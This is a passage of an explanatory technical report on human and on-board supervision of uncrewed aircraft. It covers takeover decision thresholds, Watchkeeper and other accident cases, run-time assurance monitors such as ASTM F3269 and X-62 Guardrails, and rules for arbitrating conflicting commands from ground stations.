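In two illustrative cases, *r* is 0.6. In the first, a supervisor can order a multirotor to hover, and *h* might be 0.05. The threshold is then 0.05/0.65, or about 8%, so even a modest suspicion of a fault justifies the order. In the second, a pilot has to land a large aeroplane by hand, and *h* might be 0.3. The threshold is then 0.3/0.9, or about 33%, so evidence of a fault that justifies a takeover in the first case might not justify one here.

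Delay lowers *r*, because a faulty aircraft gets closer to the ground, or further outside its safe range of speeds and angles, while the pilot waits. Suppose *r* halves every five seconds:

| Delay before takeover | *r* | Threshold if *h* = 0.05 | Threshold if *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 8% | 33% |
| 5 seconds | 0.30 | 14% | 50% |
| 10 seconds | 0.15 | 25% | 67% |

A late takeover therefore needs stronger evidence than an early one. Eventually, the pilot may be sure that the controller is faulty but no longer be able to help. Taking over may also become riskier with time, since an aircraft at a steep angle is harder to fly, and that would raise the thresholds further.

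But waiting also gives the pilot information. Suppose five more seconds of watching would show for certain whether the controller is faulty. A pilot who waits never disturbs a healthy controller, but gets only the reduced benefit *r′* = 0.3 if there is a fault. Acting immediately is better when

*p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *h* > *p* × *r′*,

or *p* > *h* / (*r* − *r′* + *h*). For the hovering multirotor this gives 0.05/0.35, or 14%, and for the hand-flown aeroplane 0.3/0.6, or 50%. (These match the five-second row of the table only because *r* happens to halve in that time.) A pilot who is 10% sure of a fault should take over the multirotor if the choice is now or never, but should watch for five seconds if doing so will settle the matter. Real observation is less conclusive, so the right threshold lies somewhere between 8% and 14%.

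The rule treats all crashes as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. On 11 December 2025 a faulty navigation module took a fixed-wing test drone outside its permitted area on Salisbury Plain, in southern England. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) reports that the ground operator first tried to recover control, then confirmed that the drone was not over a populated area and brought it straight down. The check took time but reduced the danger to other people. The rule can account for such differences if *r* and *h* measure expected harm, so that a crash in a field counts for much less than one in a town.

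### How likely is a fault?

An unexpected manoeuvre is often weaker evidence of a fault than it looks. Suppose, for illustration, that a mature controller develops a dangerous fault on one flight in 1,000. The supervisor sees an unexpected turn on 90% of the faulty flights, and also on 2% of the healthy ones, perhaps because the aircraft is avoiding traffic or a colleague has changed its route. Out of 100,000 flights, there would be unexpected turns on 90 faulty flights and 1,998 healthy ones. The probability of a fault after such a turn is then

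90 / (90 + 1,998) ≈ 4%.

This is below even the lower threshold of 8%, so the supervisor should keep watching. Now suppose the screen shows the reason for nine in ten of the healthy turns and never for a faulty one. Unexplained turns then come from about 200 healthy flights and the same 90 faulty ones, so the probability that an unexplained turn is faulty rises to 31%. That is more than enough to order a hover, but just short of the 33% needed for the risky manual landing.

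A good display therefore improves the pilot's decision without making the pilot faster. On the T150 flight, the crew had switched off the audible alerts for mode changes, and the pilot did not immediately understand his colleague's warning about the height limit. According to the AAIB, after the accident on Salisbury Plain the operator added a clear alert for the remote pilot and software that can switch to other sources of navigation.

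The starting probability matters just as much. If untested software has a dangerous fault on one flight in 20, the same unexpected turn occurs on 4,500 faulty flights and 1,900 healthy ones, so the probability of a dangerous fault is 70% before anyone looks at the screen. On the first flight of a new version, the crew should be ready to take over at the first surprise. In a delivery fleet that has flown the same software for a year, that readiness would cause many needless takeovers.

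### WK050: an engine cut during a safe climb

Watchkeeper is a British Army surveillance aircraft that can land automatically. On 13 June 2018, Watchkeeper WK050 had an accident while landing at West Wales Airport near Aberporth. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released its accident report in July 2019 after a freedom of information request, with some technical and other details removed.

According to the report findings quoted in BBC News' *MoD drone crashed into tree near Aberporth, report reveals*, the aircraft touched down beyond its planned point and veered right. Its computer did not register the landing, so near the end of the runway it automatically abandoned the landing, increased power and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 40 feet (12 metres), and the aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree about 900 metres beyond the landing point, less than a mile from a school that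 was holding its sports day.

The report concluded that pressing the engine cut "was the cause of the accident". If the crew had taken no action, the aircraft would have completed its climb and they could have ordered another approach. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* reverses this finding, stating that the aircraft would have completed the climb if the crew had taken control. That version would wrongly make WK050 an example of a crew intervening too little.

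The crew had some evidence of a fault, because the aircraft had landed in the wrong place and the computer had not detected the touchdown. But the threshold rule concerns what the controller was doing at the moment of the takeover, and by then it was making the aircraft climb away from a runway it could no longer use. Climbing is a sensible response to a failed landing, even when a sensor error caused the failure.

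The engine cut also had an unusually high *h*, close to 1, because at 12 metres, with the end of the runway approaching, it was almost certain to bring down a healthy aircraft. Even if *r* had been 1, its maximum, the pilot would have needed to be about 50% sure that the controller was faulty. Realistically, *r* was far lower, because an aircraft with a faulty controller would probably have crashed with its engine off too. If *r* was 0.2, the pilot needed to be 83% sure.

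The same button might have been the right choice a few seconds earlier, while the aircraft was still rolling on the runway, because cutting the engine could have helped it stop. The value of *h* rose from a small value to nearly 1 as the wheels left the ground, even if nothing about the button changed. The quoted findings do not include the pilot's reason for pressing it. He may have decided to stop the aircraft on the ground and acted too late. A ground station could reduce this danger by requiring a second, deliberate action before it cuts the engine in flight, but the extra step would also delay a cut that was needed.

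### WK031: an override chosen in advance

Nearly four years earlier, on 16 October 2014, another Watchkeeper crashed at the same airport after the opposite sensor error. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 181240* (2015), an entry in a volunteer-edited database, states that in worsening weather the crew selected Master Override so that the aircraft would not automatically abandon its landing. The aircraft, WK031, then registered a touchdown while still in the air. FlightGlobal reports that it was 10 to 15 feet up and "pitched rapidly nose down", as it would to slow itself on the ground.

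An object falling freely from 10 to 15 feet lands in 0.8 to 1.0 seconds, which gives an idea of how little time anyone had to recognise the false touchdown, let alone correct it.

Master Override was a partial takeover in which the crew stopped the automatic system from deciding whether to abandon the landing but left it every other decision. They did this before anything had gone wrong with the approach. The threshold rule is harder to apply to such a choice because the override stays in force whatever happens next. The override avoids needless aborted landings, but it also removes protection for the rest of the approach, including protection against faults that nobody has thought of. An override that expired after a few seconds, or that cancelled only one named cause of an abort, would keep more of that protection.

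The two accidents shared a weakness in how the aircraft detected the ground. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) explains that Watchkeeper's software used height and acceleration data to work out whether the aircraft had touched down. The manufacturer had not used a switch on the landing gear for this because rough landing strips would probably break it. The nosewheel did have a switch, but it only stopped the laser and radar from transmitting on the ground.

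The Defence Safety Authority (2016) investigated after a third aircraft, WK006, crashed at Boscombe Down on 2 November 2015. The Register quotes its conclusion that the flawed logic "still carries an undefined safety risk" unless someone could show that no other conditions would produce a false signal. A year and a half after that warning was published, WK050 failed to detect a real touchdown. A crew who knew this history had good reason to distrust the aircraft's touchdown signal but much less reason to distrust its ability to climb, and the pilot of WK050 interrupted the climb.

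### How quickly people take over

In the T150 and WK050 accidents, people took control from automation that was working correctly. The Malloy T005, a small drone on a test flight at White Waltham Airfield on 2 April 2024, had a real fault, and its crew reacted too slowly. The AAIB (2025) reports that the company was testing new software for following objects by camera. It had tested the software in a simulator that represented a less powerful drone with a slower throttle, so the software commanded too much power on the real one. When the pilot selected the automatic mode, the drone climbed and veered left.

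The pilot shouted "kill, kill, kill" and tried to end the flight from his main controller. The command had no effect because, on this model alone, the main controller could not end the flight while the automatic mode was on. He then used a backup controller, which worked, but by then about ten seconds had passed since the throttle surged. About a second later, the drone hit a parked, unoccupied aircraft 230 metres from the launch point and 50 metres outside the area the company normally used.

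If the fault began near the launch point, the drone averaged about 21 metres a second, and ending the flight two or three seconds earlier would have brought it down inside the usual area. The main controller's refusal probably delayed the crew by at least that long. The pilot had spent about five minutes practising flight termination in a simulator and did not know about the restriction. A second crew member could also have ended the flight when he heard the shout, but the pilot did so first.

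Dent's *Automation Again* reports that an advisory board at CHIRP, a British confidential safety reporting scheme, thought the pilot should first have switched the automatic mode off again. That would at least have let his main controller end the flight. The board suggested that the crew had planned to rely on termination because the drone had no satellite position fix, and so thought of it before anything simpler. This explanation is plausible and suggests that crews should rehearse the order of their responses as well as each response alone.

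The T150 pilot was much faster. He changed mode twice within about a second and applied full power less than a second later, but still lost the aircraft. Reaction time alone is therefore a poor measure of a takeover. The pilot has to notice the change, understand what the automation is doing, choose a response and carry it out correctly, and may fail at any of these steps.

A pilot who expects a problem may still be slow to take control. On 10 June 2021 a two-seat microlight hit the ground in Kent during a practice engine failure, and the AAIB (2021) found that its commander had delayed taking control. The commander was on board, with no link delay, and the emergency was a planned exercise. A remote supervisor who has watched hours of normal flight has fewer cues and less warning.

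These accidents give useful timings, but reports that leave out the successes can't supply *r* or *h*. An operator could estimate both in a simulator by running faulty and healthy controllers, with some crews free to take over and others told only to watch. Suppose each group flew 100 times, with these invented results:

| Controller | Crashes when the crew only watched | Crashes when the crew could take over |
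|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 80 | 32 |
| Healthy | 1 | 6 |

Here *r* is 0.48 and *h* is 0.05, which gives a threshold of about 9%. The estimate of *h* is based on only 6 crashes. A repeat of the experiment could easily produce 2 or 11 crashes by chance, which would change the threshold to 2% or 17%. Both *r* and *h* describe a policy of allowing takeovers. To find the effect of each takeover, the operator would also have to count how often the crews used the option.

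Surprise is harder to reproduce in a simulator. If half the simulated flights contain a fault, crews soon learn to expect one and take over faster than they would at work. With a fault on one flight in 20, the operator needs 2,000 flights to observe 100 faults, and even that rate is far higher than a supervisor of a mature fleet would see. Simulator results are therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well a crew will respond to a fault.

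### YFQ-42A: a fault just after take-off

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. One crashed shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026, without injuring anyone. The company traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, Ryan reports in *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*. The YFQ-42A resumed flying after software changes. The company's president said the fault came from a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

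Neither account covers what the ground crew did or how long the aircraft was in trouble. It is still possible to work out roughly how much time any crew would have. Suppose an aircraft has reached 100 metres at 70 metres a second when its autopilot puts it into a steady descent. To recover, it has to stop sinking before it reaches the ground. If it can accelerate upwards at half the strength of gravity, or 4.9 metres per second squared, a sink rate of *v* takes *v*²/9.8 metres to stop. The time left for the crew is then as follows:

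| Angle of descent | Sink rate | Height needed to recover | Time to notice, decide and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 6 m/s | 4 m | 16 seconds |
| 10° | 12 m/s | 15 m | 7 seconds |
| 20° | 24 m/s | 58 m | 1.7 seconds |

A geostationary satellite link would use up another half-second in each case. At five degrees, a well-prepared crew has a fair chance of saving the aircraft. At 20 degrees, the crew would have to recognise the fault and send the right command in less time than the T150 pilot spent changing modes and adding power. At half the height, no crew could save the aircraft from the steepest descent, because recovery alone takes 58 metres.

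A takeover command must also be able to work despite the fault. An autopilot uses the weight and balance point to predict how the aircraft will respond when a control surface moves. If the balance point is further back than the software assumes, for example, the nose responds more strongly than expected and the autopilot may overcorrect. A supervisor's order to climb would normally go through the same autopilot, which would carry it out using the same wrong calculation. The hand-held backup that Baca and colleagues describe avoids this problem because its commands bypass the failed computer, but their aircraft is a small multirotor. A person on the ground would find it much harder to fly an unstable jet by hand within a few seconds of take-off.

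For a fault like this one, *r* is therefore likely to be small for any takeover from the ground, even with an alert crew. An on-board backup could respond sooner if it did not depend on the same calculation. If the wrong figure is already in the autopilot before take-off, a crew can look for it by comparing the autopilot's weight and balance with measured values while the aircraft is parked, when stopping the flight would only cause a delay.

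## On-board monitors that switch to a simpler controller

Some controller faults leave a ground crew only a second or two to respond. An onboard backup can act sooner because its commands don't have to cross a control link. In run-time assurance, software on the aircraft checks the main controller throughout the flight and switches to a simpler, trusted controller when the aircraft nears an unsafe state.

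### How run-time assurance works

Suppose a neural network flies a survey aircraft that must stay inside a test range. The network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, so engineers can't confirm by reading the software that it will always turn back in time. Testing alone would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that the network makes a dangerous mistake less than once in a million flight hours, an operator would need about three million flight hours without one, and would have to start again after retraining the network.

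Run-time assurance makes safety depend on other software instead:

1. The **main controller**, here the neural network, proposes a command.
2. The **monitor** predicts whether the backup could still keep the aircraft inside its limits after that command.
3. If it could, the **switch** passes the command on.
4. If it could not, the switch connects the **backup controller**, which carries out a simple manoeuvre such as a level turn away from the boundary.
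5. A **return rule** sets the conditions for giving control back. For example, the aircraft may have to fly away from the boundary for ten seconds while the network's commands stay acceptable.

The monitor calculates only whether there is still room to recover. It does not need an estimate of the probability that the network is faulty, which a person using the threshold rule for takeovers does need. It will also trigger if a healthy network flies the aircraft too close to the boundary.

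Hobbs and colleagues distinguish three ways of intervening. A switching design uses a planned manoeuvre and then returns control to the main controller. A latched design keeps the backup in charge for longer, until the aircraft meets set conditions. A filter changes the main controller's command as little as possible. If the main controller commands 40 degrees of bank when only 25 is safe, a filter sends 25, while a switching design replaces that command with a planned turn. The filter disturbs the flight less but has to calculate a new safe command at every step, whereas a switching design can rely on one manoeuvre that engineers have already tested.

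### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to Simplex, an architecture that Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 for upgrading control software safely. In 2001 Sha described an aviation version that uses "simplicity to control complexity", with a high-assurance controller protecting a high-performance one. The backup can fly less efficiently or abandon the task, as long as it is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

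ASTM, an American standards organisation, published F3269, its first standard for the method, in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks. That could be a neural network or a computer built for cars. The second edition also adds a component to the list above, an input manager that checks sensor data before the monitor and the backup use them.

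The standard sets two limits. Crossing the outer limit means that the whole system has failed. The inner limit, or trigger threshold, is where the backup takes over. A flight can then go in four ways:

- The aircraft never crosses the threshold, and the main controller flies throughout.
- The backup takes over, brings the aircraft back and returns control.
- The backup keeps the aircraft safe but can't return control.
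- The backup fails, and the aircraft crosses the outer limit.

Designers may use the system only where a monitor can detect the problem and a backup can handle it. For example, if the monitor works above 50 metres but the backup's level turn is safe only above 100 metres, the pair covers only flight above 100 metres, and the aircraft needs another safeguard for landing.

The standard's formula for this coverage is the overlap between the combined area of all the monitors and the combined area of all the backups. Read literally, it would include a place where the only monitor detects low speed and the only backup avoids hills. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition better by requiring a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* backup.

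They also explain that the monitor, switch and backup need the same level of assurance that the main controller would otherwise have needed. Engineers then do the hard checking on these smaller programs, and can retrain the network without repeating most of that checking.

*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes checks on monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. Engineers wrote the monitors' rules in Copilot, a language for monitors, and a second tool proved that the C code generated from them matched the rules. Randomised tests gave evidence that the monitors would not crash and would use limited time and memory. In flight, the monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite position signal. People still have to judge whether the rules are the right ones, because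 the proof covers only their translation into code.

Some tasks have no simple backup. The emergency landing system that Guerin and colleagues designed for a city drone is itself a neural network, so it needs its own monitor. The only simple part is the parachute that backs it up.

### How far from the boundary the backup must act

Suppose an aircraft flies straight at the edge of its range at 40 metres a second, and its backup turns away at constant height with 30 degrees of bank. The radius of the turn depends on the speed *V*, the bank angle *φ* and gravity *g*:

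*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*) = 40² / (9.807 × tan 30°) ≈ 283 metres.

The aircraft gets one turn radius closer to the boundary before it is flying parallel to the boundary. It also covers 40 metres during each second of delay before the turn. The last column below adds a wind of 10 metres a second blowing towards the boundary.

| Who starts the turn | Delay | Minimum distance, no wind | Minimum distance, with wind |
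|---|---|---|---|
| On-board switch | 0.5 seconds | 303 m | 427 m |
| Fast takeover from the ground | 3 seconds | 403 m | 552 m |
| Slow takeover from the ground | 10 seconds | 683 m | 902 m |

Wind matters more here than the difference between an on-board switch and a fast ground crew. It carries the aircraft towards the boundary throughout the turn, and the aircraft must now turn through 104 degrees before it stops getting closer. Increasing the bank from 30 to 45 degrees reduces the turn radius to 163 metres and shortens every distance in the no-wind column by about 120 metres. The wings must then produce lift equal to 1.41 times the aircraft's weight, up from 1.15 times.

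These distances leave no margin for position errors or for the time the aircraft takes to roll into the turn. Unlike the on-board switch, a ground takeover also needs a working link.

If the monitor triggered at a fixed distance from every edge of a square range 2 km across, in still air the on-board switch would leave the main controller 49% of the area, the fast ground takeover 36% and the slow one 10%. A monitor that accounts for the aircraft's direction gives up less space. An aircraft approaching at 30 degrees to the boundary needs only 48 metres with the on-board switch, because it has less far to turn. ASTM allows such moving thresholds but warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

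### A hazard analysis of a neural-network wingman

Hobbs and colleagues analysed a test called Have Leash, in which a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a crewed leader. The wingman would stand in for an uncrewed aircraft but carry a safety pilot and a test engineer. They aimed to find design requirements before anyone built the system.

The network sends its commands to a filter that prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside the range. The filter chooses the command closest to the network's that satisfies every safety constraint, and passes it to a selector. A separate monitor watches quantities such as speed, roll and angle of attack. If any of these exceeds its limit, or if the safety pilot asks for control, the monitor switches the selector to the pilot's commands.

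In this design, the safety pilot has final authority and the ground station cannot send steering commands. The test conductor on the ground chooses the tests, watches the aircraft's data, talks to the crews and can stop a test. Losing the link would therefore remove the conductor's advice but no means of recovery, since those are all on board.

The team went through the signals between these parts, looking for commands that could be unsafe. The table gives some examples.

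| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| The network commands a collision or an exit from the range | Its training ignored the limits | Penalise such commands in training, or train with the filter running |
| The network sends nothing | Software fault | Send a default value and notify the pilot |
| The filter sends an unsafe command | Wrong position data | Check data against their history and the aircraft's physical limits |
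| The filter sends an unsafe command | One part uses feet per second, the next expects knots | Make both parts use the same units and format |
| The filter acts too late | Its calculation overruns | Require it to finish within part of its time slot |
| The filter finds no safe command | The crew switched it off, then on again when already too close | Warn the crew before they switch it back on |
| The pilot takes over too early | The pilot doesn't know the automatic limits well | Brief the limits before every test |

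The analysis also led the team to add signals that let the crew see the network's status and adjust the filter, and others that recorded what both had done. The team decided that the crew's interface should check before each test that the wingman is far enough from the boundary and the leader for the filter to work. In the boundary example, that check would reject a head-on start 250 metres from the edge.

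One proposed change is for the filter to use the network's last command in its calculation if the network stops sending commands. This needs care because a repeated old command hid a crashed program from the autopilot in the PX4 discussion described earlier. Here the filter still checks the old command for collisions and boundary violations, which removes much of the danger, but the crew also needs the separate warning that the network has stopped.

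An analysis like this can find faults that no single component has, such as a mismatch between a filter that works in feet per second and a selector that works in knots, which may both pass their own tests. The analysis does not give probabilities, and Hobbs and colleagues left designers to set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms. They described the detailed requirements as work in progress. The method also cannot prove that the list of unsafe actions is complete.

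The results also depend heavily on the safety pilot. The selector switches control to the pilot if the filter sends nothing, and the pilot checks the instruments by looking out of the window. Flights would be limited to daytime and good weather, and the pilot would take control if other traffic came close. A remote pilot of an uncrewed aircraft can't look out of the window and may have no link to the aircraft, so designers would have to replace the safety pilot with another on-board backup and analyse the system again.

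### Flight tests on the X-62

Most of the published flight evidence comes from the X-62 VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The Air Current reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft exceeds a limit, the experimental controller switches off and the safety pilot takes over.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer monitor on this aircraft in September 2024. The monitor, called Guardrails, continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the backup, a level 180-degree turn, began at that moment. It then finds *h*, the smallest margin to any limit along that path. Instead of switching abruptly, it blends the two sets of commands:

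command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, where *λ* = e^(−*βh*).

The constant *β* sets how early the backup gains influence. With an illustrative *β* of 0.5 and a margin measured in seconds, the backup has 14% of the control at four seconds, 61% at one second and full control at zero.

Over five flights, the team completed 14 test points, with limits on height, position and the g-forces on the pilot. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards a forbidden area, but the aircraft kept flying parallel to the area's edge. The measured g-force slightly exceeded its limit in some tests because the aircraft's response was more complex than the monitor's model of it. The tests showed that the monitor can restrain deliberately bad commands, but a human pilot flew throughout, so they didn't measure how often the monitor would need to restrain a learned controller.

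Later tests put machine-learning controllers in charge. In autumn 2025, a project called Have Remy flew at least five AI agents on about six flights to practise dodging simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, the crew took control whenever an agent escaped a missile, was hit or exceeded the safety parameters. The magazine does not report how many of these takeovers were for safety.

In April 2026, an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights but gives no figures for monitor interventions. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* says a parallel programme tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by users, but it also gives no figures.

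These flights show that learned controllers can fly a fighter through demanding tasks when backed up by a monitor and a crew, but they don't establish how safe the combination is. Even if none of the 27 intercepts had involved a dangerous command, the true rate could still be about one intercept in ten, at 95% confidence. Pilots' takeovers are also an incomplete measure of safety. The Star's *AI takes the controls of a fighter jet* (2024) reported that pilots had never needed to disengage the AI in about twenty earlier tests, but that figure doesn't cover interventions by automatic monitors.

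*Aero-VPA* (2026) compares a learned flight controller with and without its safety monitor. On one mission, the controller succeeded in 7 of 36 attempts alone and in 19 of 36 with the monitor. Across the wider benchmark of 180 missions, the monitor nudged this controller about twice per mission on average and made it back off nearly once. ASTM advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor main controller, and having to intervene on nearly every flight is a sign that the main controller is poor.

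### When the monitor shares a faulty sensor

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the main controller may make the same mistake. In the Global Hawk accident of June 2017, a backup that relied on the faulty navigation unit would have rolled the aircraft the same way the main controller did.

To see how much this matters, suppose a controller gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and an independent monitor misses 1% of them. One then gets through every 100,000 hours. But if 5% of the dangerous commands come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor, the share that gets through is

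0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%,

or one every 17,000 hours. Making the monitor's software perfect would improve this only to one every 20,000 hours.

The input manager in ASTM's design can catch some false readings. It first rejects impossible values, such as a heading of 400 degrees. It then compares each reading with others, which can expose a possible but false value, such as a heading that changes while the aircraft is flying straight. The comparison works best with at least three independent sources, because when only two disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. The Global Hawk was flying with only two navigation units switched on.

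### When the monitor switches too often

Suppose the monitor in the boundary example takes control 303 metres from the edge and returns it at 304. If the network is still steering towards the boundary, the aircraft will turn straight back, and control will switch repeatedly between the network and the simpler controller, which engineers call chattering. The usual remedy is to return control much further inside the limit, perhaps at 500 metres, and only after a delay. ASTM also requires designers to prevent harmful jolts at each switch.

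Blending removes the sudden switch, but the pilot and the backup can still conflict. When the pilot kept pushing the X-62 towards its minimum height, the aircraft bobbed gently as the backup's share of control rose and fell. Guardrails also began to intervene well above that height. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they chose to leave the pilot more authority.

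The harm from a false alarm depends on what the backup does. Suppose a fleet flies 5,000 hours a year and its monitors trigger needlessly once every ten hours. If the backup makes a level turn, the fleet has 500 short interruptions a year. If it ends the flight, the operator loses 500 flights and perhaps many of the aircraft. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo aircraft project in which the monitor ends the flight after a boundary violation. A monitor that does this needs far stronger evidence before it acts than one that only turns the aircraft round.

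### Hazards that nobody specified

A monitor enforces only the limits its designers gave it. Guardrails kept the X-62 within its height limits and away from forbidden areas, but it did not control airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. The team suggested adding limits on pitch and on the wings' angle to the air. The Have Leash filter also took no account of the turbulent wake behind the leader, which could make the wingman lose control, so the safety pilot had to watch for the wake.

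Designers can reduce this problem by monitoring the aircraft's behaviour as well as the controller's commands. A check on commands alone would miss a fault later in the control chain, such as the autopilot error that led to the YFQ-42A crash. A monitor with a limit on sink rate could detect the descent whether it was caused by an autopilot error, ice or an unforeseen problem. But it would respond later than a check on commands, because the aircraft has to start sinking first.

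### Handing the aircraft to a person

If the backup is a person, the monitor may hand them an aircraft that is already in trouble. During Have Remy, one agent trying to turn left instead banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats before the aircraft dived. The crew could feel this happening, but a remote supervisor would see it only on a screen, after the link's delay.

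An automatic backup can put the aircraft into a steady, familiar state before a person takes over. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an autopilot with simpler software as the first backup and the pilot as the second. For the survey aircraft, the simpler software could level the wings, climb if necessary and then circle well inside the range. At 40 metres a second and 30 degrees of bank, each circle takes about 44 seconds, so five circles give the supervisor nearly four minutes to read the data and match the console to the aircraft's settings.

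This arrangement works only if the aircraft can still fly level. If it can't, giving control to a person may be the only option left, and the monitor should then report to the supervisor which limit the aircraft crossed and which backup failed. With only a single alarm tone, like the one at Nogales, the supervisor would have to work that out while the aircraft fell.

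## Conflicting commands, false commands and flight termination

An aircraft with a main ground station, a backup station and an on-board monitor can receive commands from three places. Conflicting control occurs when two of them try to direct the same part of the flight at once, or when the aircraft follows a command that is out of date or that the sender had no authority to give. Two stations can share the work without conflict, for example when one points the camera while the other flies the aircraft. But any backup that can fly the aircraft can also send commands that conflict with another station's, so designers have to decide in advance which command the aircraft will follow.

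### How commands come to conflict

**Two stations command at once.** Suppose an aircraft is heading for a hill. The main station orders a 20-degree bank to the left. The backup crew, who believe the main station has failed, order 20 degrees to the right. Either turn would clear the hill. But if each station sends ten commands a second and the autopilot follows whichever arrived last, the commanded bank reverses 20 times a second, much faster than the aircraft can roll, so its wings stay roughly level and it flies into the hill.

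**An old command arrives late.** A crew orders a descent to 300 metres over a congested satellite link. Seconds later they see traffic below and order a climb to 600 metres by direct radio. The climb command arrives first. When the delayed descent command arrives, the aircraft starts down towards the traffic. The same crew sent both commands, and each was sensible when they sent it.

**Ground and on-board software can conflict.** An RQ-4B Global Hawk crashed in a field near Grand Forks Air Force Base, North Dakota, on 6 August 2021. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* explains that a workstation in the ground station locked up, so the aircraft had to return on its preprogrammed route. It did not descend as planned because the pilot had not cut the ground station's connection before the aircraft reached the start of its approach. In March 2016, a working uplink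 had similarly taken a Predator off its emergency route.

**Someone with no right to command sends an order.** An intruder can do this, but so can a crew by mistake, as when the crew in Kuwait transmitted on another aircraft's frequency. The right to command depends on the person, the aircraft and the time. A pilot who handed over an aircraft a minute ago no longer has the right to command it, even though her training and equipment are the same.

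### Rules for choosing between commands

| Rule | Which command the aircraft obeys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive holder | Those of one named station, until it releases control | If the holder fails without releasing control, nobody can command |
| Fixed priority | Those of the highest-ranking source that is sending | A mistaken source at the top overrides everyone |
| Latest command wins | The most recent one, from any station | Stations undo each other's orders |
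| Time-limited grant | Those of one station, which must keep renewing its right | After a failure, nobody commands until the grant runs out |

Exclusive control works well in a planned handover, where the old crew can release control, but it prevents anyone else from stepping in to help. In June 2016, a crew that had just handed over a Reaper watched it fall and could not intervene.

Fixed priority suits cases where one source is clearly more trustworthy, such as the safety pilot in the Have Leash test, who could override a neural network. The ranking is harder to justify between two ground stations. The main station's crew usually know more about the flight, but the backup exists for when they are wrong or their equipment is faulty.

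A "latest command wins" rule is easy to build and works tolerably well when crews send occasional commands and talk to each other. The designer still has to define "latest". If it means the last command to arrive, a delayed command can override a newer one. If it means the last command sent, the aircraft has to rely on the stations' clocks, and if one station's clock runs ten seconds fast, each of its commands will override anything the other station sends in the next ten seconds.

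Numbering the commands solves the problem within one station, because the aircraft can reject any command with a lower number than the last one it accepted. In the traffic example, the descent would be number 41 and the climb number 42, so the aircraft would ignore the descent when it arrived. If two stations count separately, the aircraft can issue a second number each time control passes between them, and the station taking control attaches that number to every command. An old number then shows that a command came from a station that no longer holds control, however recently its crew sent it.

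### Why a backup station can't decide alone

A backup crew usually monitors the main station through regular heartbeat messages sent over a ground network. If the heartbeats stop arriving, the main station may have failed, or it may still be flying the aircraft while the network between the two is broken or the backup's own receiver has failed. The backup crew cannot tell which from the missing heartbeats alone.

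If the backup station takes control whenever it loses contact with the main station, both will sometimes command the aircraft at once. Always waiting for confirmation that the main station has failed will sometimes leave the aircraft with no commander. Suppose the main station fails once in 1,000 hours and the network between the stations fails once in 100 hours. In 1,000 hours, the backup would lose contact 11 times on average, and the main station would still be in command in ten of those cases. A second network would make false alarms rarer, but if contact were lost on both, the backup still could not tell whether the main station had failed.

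A third ground site could break the tie by approving the takeover. That settles which station should command the aircraft, but a main station cut off from the other sites won't receive the decision and will keep transmitting, so the aircraft still has to reject its commands.

The aircraft is the natural place to decide which station has control, because both control links end there. It can't tell whether the main station has failed or is only unreachable, but it doesn't need to, because a station that can't reach the aircraft can't command it in either case. The backup station can therefore request control from the aircraft, which can reject the request as long as it still receives signals from the main station.

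This makes both ground stations depend on one piece of on-board software. If it crashes and rejects all commands, neither station can control the aircraft. Engineers should therefore keep the software small, check it as carefully as they check the autopilot, and make the lost-link procedure start if it fails.

### A five-second grant

Suppose the aircraft grants control to one station for five seconds at a time, and the station renews the grant once a second. If the renewals stop, the grant expires and the aircraft accepts a request from the backup.

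At 60 metres a second, a station that fails just after a renewal leaves the aircraft without a commander for

60 × 5 = 300 metres.

If the station fails just before its next renewal is due, one second of the grant has already passed, and the aircraft flies 240 metres before the grant expires. If the backup waits for the aircraft to report the expiry and then replies over a geostationary satellite, this adds at least 0.477 seconds, or about 29 metres.

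This delay ensures that the aircraft never obeys two stations at once. The aircraft times the grant using only its own clock, so the stations' clocks don't have to agree. In cruising flight, with the autopilot holding the path, the 300 metres covered in those five seconds matter little. On a three-degree approach, the aircraft loses 16 metres of height in the same time, and a hand-flown landing may not have that much height to spare.

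A shorter grant reduces the distance but lapses more often. On the imaginary link described earlier, with ten random interruptions an hour averaging two seconds, a five-second grant would lapse roughly once an hour. Most of those lapses would be harmless if no one else had claimed control and the aircraft let the same station renew as soon as the link returned. But a backup that automatically claimed control at every lapse would cause an unplanned takeover about once an hour.

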